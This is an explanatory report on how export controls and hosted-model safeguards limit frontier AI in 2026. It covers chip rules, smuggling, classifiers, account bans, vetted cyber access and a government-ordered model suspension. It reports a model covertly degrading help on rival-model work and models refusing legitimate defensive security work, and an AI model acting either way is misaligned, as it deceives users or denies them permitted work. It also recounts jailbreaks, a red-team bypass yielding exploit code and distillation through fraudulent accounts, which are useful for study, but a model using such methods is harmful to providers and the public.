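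The rule still controls chips rather than directly licensing the rental of computing power. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will give a covered customer access to a significant volume of computing power. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The access can be direct or indirect, and the data centre can be in any country. BIS decides on applications case by case.

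A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in the US rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing one customer's chips between two linked data centres.

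A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The location of the customer's own office doesn't matter, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is covered but a German company's Beijing office is not. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

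Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 2,000 H100 chips and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the exporter needs a licence. If the data centre planned to rent the subsidiary only 500, the total would be 7.9 million and this part of the rule would not require a licence. If it later raised the number to 1,000, the data centre itself would need a licence for the change of use, even though the chips had already arrived. Operators that were supplying covered customers above the limit before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

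The introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for companies in another. It does not make clear whether an operator has to add together the use of several covered customers who each stay below the limit.

BIS also imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using links to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and began consulting businesses about the effects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

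The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users of a shop or social network see. This is one of the few places where the rule depends on what the computing is for. To use the exemption, an operator has to know that its customer is running a recommender system and has not switched to training a language model.

Data centres inside the United States appear to be a larger gap. A sale between two American companies on American soil is not an export, and "transfer (in-country)" in these rules refers to transfers within a foreign country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* (4 December 2026) that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also withdrawn the control on model weights that its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*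 (2025) had introduced, so the new rule does not cover the weights.

### Is buying a hosted model's outputs covered?

A Chinese company might pay for answers from a model that runs in a foreign data centre without ever renting a chip. It is unsettled whether this counts as access to computing power. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company. BIS could argue that this wording includes generating answers, since that uses chips for the customer's benefit. But access to computing power could also mean being able to decide what the chips compute, which an ordinary customer of a hosted model cannot do because the provider has already chosen the program.

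The second reading seems more likely for ordinary purchases. The rule's summary describes data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" and does not mention the sale of model outputs. Its stated concern is that Chinese companies will train their own advanced models, although a later passage also mentions running them.

BIS's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau has historically held that a company does not export software by hosting it on a US server for foreign users if they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A hosted model fits that description well. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. The bureau's position on software is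 useful background but not a ruling on model outputs, so a provider with a very large Chinese customer would want an answer from BIS. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The question matters less because the threshold is so high. Even on the broader reading, the rule would apply only if a customer bought enough answers to account for more than 12,000,000 TPP of chips at one data centre or linked group, which few customers would do. If the provider answered from servers in the United States, the chip export that triggers the rule would not have happened.

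### How much AI fits under the threshold

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised speed, which the US rules do not count. The calculation is then

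1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same.

A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 H100s. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and chips usually come in servers of eight. Two servers, with 16 chips and 1,280 gigabytes, are enough. Their combined TPP is about 253,000, or 2.1 percent of the threshold.

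Newer chips do not change the result much. The table uses Nvidia's published figures and assumes the user has whole eight-chip servers.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Chips at the threshold | Chips for a one-terabyte model | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 758 | 16 | 2.1% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 758 | 8 | 1.1% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 180 | 333 | 8 | 2.4% |

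The H200 line describes a server much like those Google's customers buy to run Gemini on their own premises. One of these servers could hold a trillion-weight model while using about 1 percent of what the rule allows.

A covered company could therefore rent enough H100s for about 47 copies of the model without reaching the threshold. Each copy can work on many requests at once. A single copy would be plenty for a small group of hackers or a research institute, and 47 might serve a large company. Serving a country's population or running millions of agents would take thousands of chips, which would put the company well above the threshold.

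The rule thus limits scale. It makes it harder for a company to train a leading model or to use a stolen one across an economy, but it does almost nothing to stop someone from running one escaped copy. BIS could lower the threshold, but a limit low enough to catch 16 chips would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses and laboratories. Sastry and colleagues advised governments to leave such small-scale computing alone, but they also list among their limitations specialized models that are dangerous despite needing little computing power.

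How much this matters depends on the harm. Controlling chips is a good way to hinder a rival country from automating its research or armed forces, because that depends on how much computing the country has. But a person who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one copy of the model, and only keeping the weights on the server would prevent that person from getting one.

### Smuggling and offshore rental

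Chips also get past the controls on them, perhaps in large numbers. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling, that would be around a million chips, or about 1,400 times the remote-access threshold. The number would be lower if many were newer models, which use more power and do more work.

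Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap is due to bookkeeping, because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to and China records the country where it was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan, but a smuggler would use the same route.

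The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price they consider too high for anything except AI servers. Prices rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues believe that even more chips reach China from the United States by re-export.

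This is good evidence that expensive AI equipment is reaching China through other countries. It is weaker evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which also rests on private sources and on a supply-chain model that the firm sells to clients. Trade statistics rarely match between any two countries, and an average price cannot identify particular chips. But even if the estimate were wrong by half, China would still have hundreds of thousands of chips that the controls were meant to keep out.

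The public trade figures do not include chips that stayed in Malaysia while Chinese companies used them remotely. The new rule seems to have affected this remote use within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the BIS list, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues add that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. Companies reacted this quickly because the supply chain is concentrated, as Sastry and colleagues would have expected. However, no foreign data centre owner can switch off chips that smugglers have already delivered to China.

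A smuggled chip can also run any model its owner has, including one an American provider would refuse to offer. But having the chip does not give its owner the weights of a hosted model.

### Algorithmic progress

Smuggling weakens controls on chips, and so do better algorithms, which reduce the number of chips a developer needs. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic progress among the limits of compute controls. One of their examples is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, which significantly increased what developers could get from a given amount of data and computing power. Its inventors used about as much data and computing power as had been available before.

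Regulators can measure computing power precisely, but rules with a fixed computing threshold weaken as algorithms improve, because the same amount of computing then produces a more capable model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A developer with better algorithms could stay below that threshold and still produce a stronger model than an earlier one trained above it.

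The remote-access threshold has the same weakness. Chips with a total of 12,000,000 TPP can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs rarely keep chips fully busy, and at 40 percent of the maximum the rate would be 3 × 10¹⁷. The time needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations is then

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

No developer would wait that long, so a Chinese company that stayed under the threshold could not train such a model on rented chips at a single site. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10²⁵ operations, the run would take just over a year. At 10²⁴ it would take less than six weeks. Using 8-bit numbers for most of the work could roughly halve these times. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to preserve the rule's effect, and each reduction would bring more ordinary users under the rule.

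Computing power is still an advantage. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, and a company with more chips can use the same improvements to build a stronger model. Compute controls may therefore keep a rival behind the leaders for a long time, even as the controls become less able to stop it from reaching any particular level of capability.

Hosting has the same problem. Better algorithms let other developers match a hosted model without access to its weights. Better algorithms can also fit the same ability into a smaller model, so if a stolen copy needs 16 chips this year, an equivalent model may need only two next year.

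## What can a provider control from its servers, and how well do the controls hold?

The provider of a hosted model can act when a customer opens an account, when a request arrives, while the model answers, and afterward. Its checks on what people ask for are fairly strong, but its checks on their identity are weak because it often knows little more about a customer than a payment method.

Suppose an engineer at a software company learns of a newly published flaw in a component the company uses. To test the company's repair, the engineer asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, to write code that exploits the flaw. A criminal could send exactly the same request.

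### Account, country and volume

The request includes a credential that identifies the account it belongs to. Programs usually send an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. An API key can last for years, while the Kerberos tickets that did a similar job at Athena expired after eight hours. Anthropic has stricter rules for customers with special permission to do security work. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), these customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even those in the lowest tier will be unable to use long-lived keys.

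A provider can also refuse requests from particular countries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its products in China. But a request's network address shows only roughly where the customer is, and doesn't show who owns the company. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) that companies from restricted regions were still using its services, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. Its new terms excluded companies, wherever they operated, that were more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bans Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's reason was that governments such as China's can legally compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

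This was the first time a major US AI company had publicly excluded customers because of their ownership, and it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The ban came fourteen months before the US government applied a similar test to remotely rented chips, based on the customer's parent company. Anthropic only had to change its terms of service to introduce the ban, but enforcing it is harder because someone has to find out who owns each customer. Five months after the ban, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had been using Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

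The next control is a rate limit, which caps how much an account can use in a given period. Rate limits mostly ration scarce computing power. In October 2026, subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan could use up to half of their weekly allowance on its strongest models, then pay for more. A limit that customers can pay to exceed does little to restrain a well-funded attacker, but it does restrict how much someone can do with a single account before the provider notices.

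### Classifiers and the weaker model

The engineer's request then reaches the classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. A provider can run them on the request, on the answer as the model produces it, or on both. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three areas that Fable 5's classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Since the cybersecurity classifier covers exploiting software flaws, the engineer would probably get a reply from Opus 4.8, which has its own restrictions.

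Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

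These results are good, but they come from the company selling the model, and criminals might spend far more than 1,000 hours on attacks after release. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one widely. The classifiers therefore depend on the logs and on Anthropic's ability to close accounts.

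At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction, invisible to users, that made it less helpful with building competing language models, for example with the software that runs large training jobs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the relevant passage from the 319-page technical documentation under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". By 11 June Anthropic had called this the "wrong tradeoff", according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), relaying press reports. From then on, Anthropic openly sent those requests to Opus 4.8 too. Someone running an open-weight model can keep the file and check whether it has changed, but customers of a hosted model have to rely on the provider to tell them.

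### Logs, bans and withdrawal

For Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability, Anthropic requires that business customers' requests and answers be available for 30 days, including those sent through a cloud partner. It says it uses this data only for safety, records every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The data helps Anthropic recognize attacks spread over many requests and identify harmless requests that the classifiers stopped by mistake.

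Anthropic forgoes this evidence for organisations that are exempt from data retention. Cloud partners can also limit what Anthropic does. In October 2026, Amazon Bedrock, one of the services through which Amazon sells Claude, did not support human review of automated safety warnings. Anthropic therefore offered its security programme there only to customers who already had an exemption.

If Anthropic decides that a user has broken its rules, it can warn them, suspend them or close their account. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total is roughly a thousand times the number of people who had Athena accounts in 1991. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, according to an earlier edition of the report (2026).

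| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 2025 appeal figures are Anthropic's, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful account closures. Banned users appealed in roughly 3.5 percent of cases in both periods, but their success rate tripled. This suggests Anthropic was making more mistakes, reviewing appeals more generously, or both. The true error rate is unknown, because people running fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some people with a good case never do.

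The rise in bans also does not show that the controls were working better. The total combines bans made on different grounds, which *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, from Anthropic, says include signing up from an unsupported location as well as misuse. One operator who opens 1,000 accounts and loses them all adds 1,000 to the count, and may open new accounts the next day.

A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 three days after releasing it, because of a US government directive.

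### Project Glasswing and vetted access

Most of these controls apply to a model that anyone can use, but a provider can instead limit who gets access at all. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to offer it to the public. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

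By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such abilities. A list of hand-picked partners could not grow that long, so Anthropic had a strong reason to find a way to release the model more widely.

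On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic probably got there by accepting less precise safeguards. It had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it acknowledged at the launch that the new ones would block some harmless requests. Glasswing's members received Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

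A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5, the public model, would also have Mythos 5, the restricted one, because much of the difference between them is on the server rather than in the weights.

Anthropic had a separate programme that relaxed safeguards for security professionals using its less capable models. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion of the programme, which has had three tiers since 6 October. Glasswing's members are moving into the highest tier.

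| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

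Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. For the middle tier, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation, and the organisation must confirm that it checks its employees' backgrounds and controls the devices they use. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier. All three tiers forbid extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

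An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said Anthropic might turn an organisation away if it could not confirm who the organisation was, or if there was a risk that someone would divert the model's abilities or that a government would compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

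Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. The firm then usually controls its clients' access much as Anthropic controls the firm's, giving them a finished report or repaired code but not letting them send requests to the model.

OpenAI began vetting users earlier, launching its programme on 5 February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Users could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, but the most sensitive tools required a further application. Willison (2026) found this not very different from Anthropic's approach. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was focusing less on restricting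 its models and more on verifying their users.

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. The general public got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than much more capable. By contrast, OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, presents its newest restricted model as a major advance in ability, with training to keep it within the limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern about what it could do in the wrong hands.

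### Legitimate work that gets refused

Fable 5's safeguards probably affect harmless work more often than malicious work. Anthropic reported at launch that they took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, a figure that includes correct decisions as well as mistakes. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught every one, a 5 percent rate would mean that 49 of every 50 flagged sessions were not malicious. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but the true proportion would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

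The average also doesn't show how unevenly the classifiers affect users. Someone writing marketing copy may never run into one, but biologists ran into them constantly because Anthropic chose to send most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. One example of what worried Anthropic is that Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, an ability that helps researchers design gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

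OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login. The results, published in August, are in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026):

- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, responded to 1.5 percent of the requests.
- The version for the first tier of vetted defenders responded to 2 percent.
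- GPT-5.6-Cyber, for the second tier, responded to 95 percent.

Refusing such a request is right if it comes from a criminal, so these rates don't measure wrongful refusal. But for a professional whose job is to test systems this way, the general model was nearly useless. So was the first tier, which offered the same model without OpenAI's system-level security guardrails. Removing them raised the response rate by only half a percentage point. Most of the refusals must therefore have come from the model's own training, which would explain why OpenAI trained a separate version for this work.

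Defenders complained of high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI has responded by vetting more people, and in May it said GPT-5.5 with trusted access could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it would refine them as quickly as it could. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, said the company was being deliberately conservative, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Even in December, Anthropic warned approved users that the model might refuse work their tier allowed.

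Vetting helps established organisations most. An independent researcher can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show, among other things, that it is at least a year old and has two certified testers. Reviews for the middle tier were taking longer than the two-week target because of demand, and an attacker who needs no approval can act while applicants wait.

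A better classifier would not solve this problem. Whether the exploit is legitimate depends on whose system the engineer will use it on and whether the owner has agreed, and the request's text does not contain that information. Anthropic and OpenAI try to settle this by checking the customer, so the whole system's precision depends on knowing who the customer is.

### Resold access

Athena could rely on MIT's registrar to identify its users, but a company selling to the public has no equivalent. The company can close a user's account, but the user loses little if they can get another.

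Resellers exploit this weakness by obtaining accounts in bulk and selling access to people who cannot get their own or would rather not give their names. Chinese users call such services "transfer stations". Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's own service and those of its cloud partners. The network mixed requests from AI companies collecting answers to train their own models with requests from unrelated customers, and it replaced each account that Anthropic closed.

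The provider sees the reseller as its customer. Regional rules, rate limits and bans apply to accounts, so they fall on the reseller and have little effect on the person who wrote the request. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to the 24,000 accounts, about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could send in a few weeks. The company recognized the operation from patterns across accounts, and it has since tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters exploited most often. It also shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers.

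Resale defeats some controls, but a resold request still reaches the provider's server, where classifiers can stop it and the provider can log it. The buyer never receives the weights and loses access when the provider shuts the reseller down, at least until another reseller appears. Resale is therefore a much smaller failure than weight theft. It is most serious when the request looks harmless and only the sender's identity would have given the provider a reason to refuse it.

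Providers could require a government ID from everyone, as they do from applicants to their security programmes. That would make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but it would also exclude people without suitable documents and give AI companies a record linking real names to private conversations. It would not stop a verified customer from giving others access. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users in its higher tiers address that risk by keeping the groups small enough to supervise.

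Attackers do use resold access. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers were working faster, more persistently and at lower cost, and attributed the lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, the agency added.

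The NCSC's finding shows that restricting the strongest models to vetted customers has not stopped attackers from using AI. Many of their targets had neglected basic security, and a cheap open model or a resold account for an ordinary hosted model was enough. The NCSC did not estimate how many of the attackers used resellers and how many ran open models, so its finding cannot be used to estimate the benefit of better identity checks.

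## Can a government switch off a hosted model?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two hosted models, and both were offline less than five hours after the order arrived. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept running. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

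According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government had no direct way to switch off the model, so it ordered the company to do it, under export rules that may not cover hosted models at all.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

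Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to that day. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

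The events of Friday 12 June, in Washington time, were as follows:

- In the early part of the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, an official told Axios.
- At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. This comes from a source at Anthropic.
- At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
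- At about 8:50 p.m. Anthropic's status page announced the suspension. The time is from Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice, and assumes that its clock was set to universal time.
- At 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud service announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to an outage log, Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).
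- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's side said the company had no earlier warning that the government considered Fable 5 a threat, and that it had told officials the technique was simple and worked on other companies' models.

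Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered a German engineer at a California bank and many of Anthropic's own staff.

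On paper, the order did not restrict American users. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account that Amodei telephoned Lutnick that night to say the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the account is right, the government wanted a complete shutdown and used a licence requirement to get one.

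### Eighteen days under the order

Over the weekend Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke several times with Lutnick and with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. But on Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and Herrera and Nolan quoted an Anthropic manager who was confident that the models would return within days.

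The government first relaxed the licence requirement on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions were on the list, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic still needed a licence for everyone else, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

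This letter replaced a test based on users' nationalities, which Anthropic did not know, with one it could apply because it knew which organisation held each Mythos 5 account. The change also meant that the version with fewer safeguards returned first, because the government trusted the people who would use it.

On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and said its cloud partners would follow as quickly as possible. The model had been offline for almost 19 days, after about three and a half days on sale.

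### What Anthropic changed, and who tested it

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a success rate of over 99 percent against that technique. However, the classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

The figure applies to one technique and would be a poor guide to how well the safeguards would work against a new one. According to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported that officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. On 30 June nobody was claiming that Fable 5 had such guardrails, so the government must have accepted something less.

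The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took part in the testing. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, and that both agencies found its first changes inadequate and asked for more. The heads of several agencies then approved the result one by one. Anthropic gives a more flattering account, saying that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

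Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a gap that worries the NSA. But one comes from an anonymous official and the other from the company that wanted its product available again. Without the agencies' own results, outsiders cannot tell how much safer Fable 5 was on 1 July than on 12 June.

Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to help with standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign engineers to work with the testers. It also promised a share of its computing power for government testing and research.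 These commitments will probably matter more than the classifier, because they apply to models Anthropic has not yet released.

### Was the shutdown justified?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5, could also write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only as a precaution. It said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people for that reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

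Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was disproportionate. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate work.

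Sacks said the same jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials made an argument that does not depend on the flaws in Amazon's report. One told Axios that other models did not threaten national security in the same way because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

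On this view it hardly matters that Haiku could do what Fable 5 did in the report, because a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might expose the abilities of Mythos 5, while a gap in Haiku's exposes only Haiku's own. Anthropic said nothing of the kind had happened, and the government has published no evidence that it did. Still, officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only a week after writing that it knew of no developer with adequate safeguards. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

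The administration also distrusted Anthropic for other reasons. It had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

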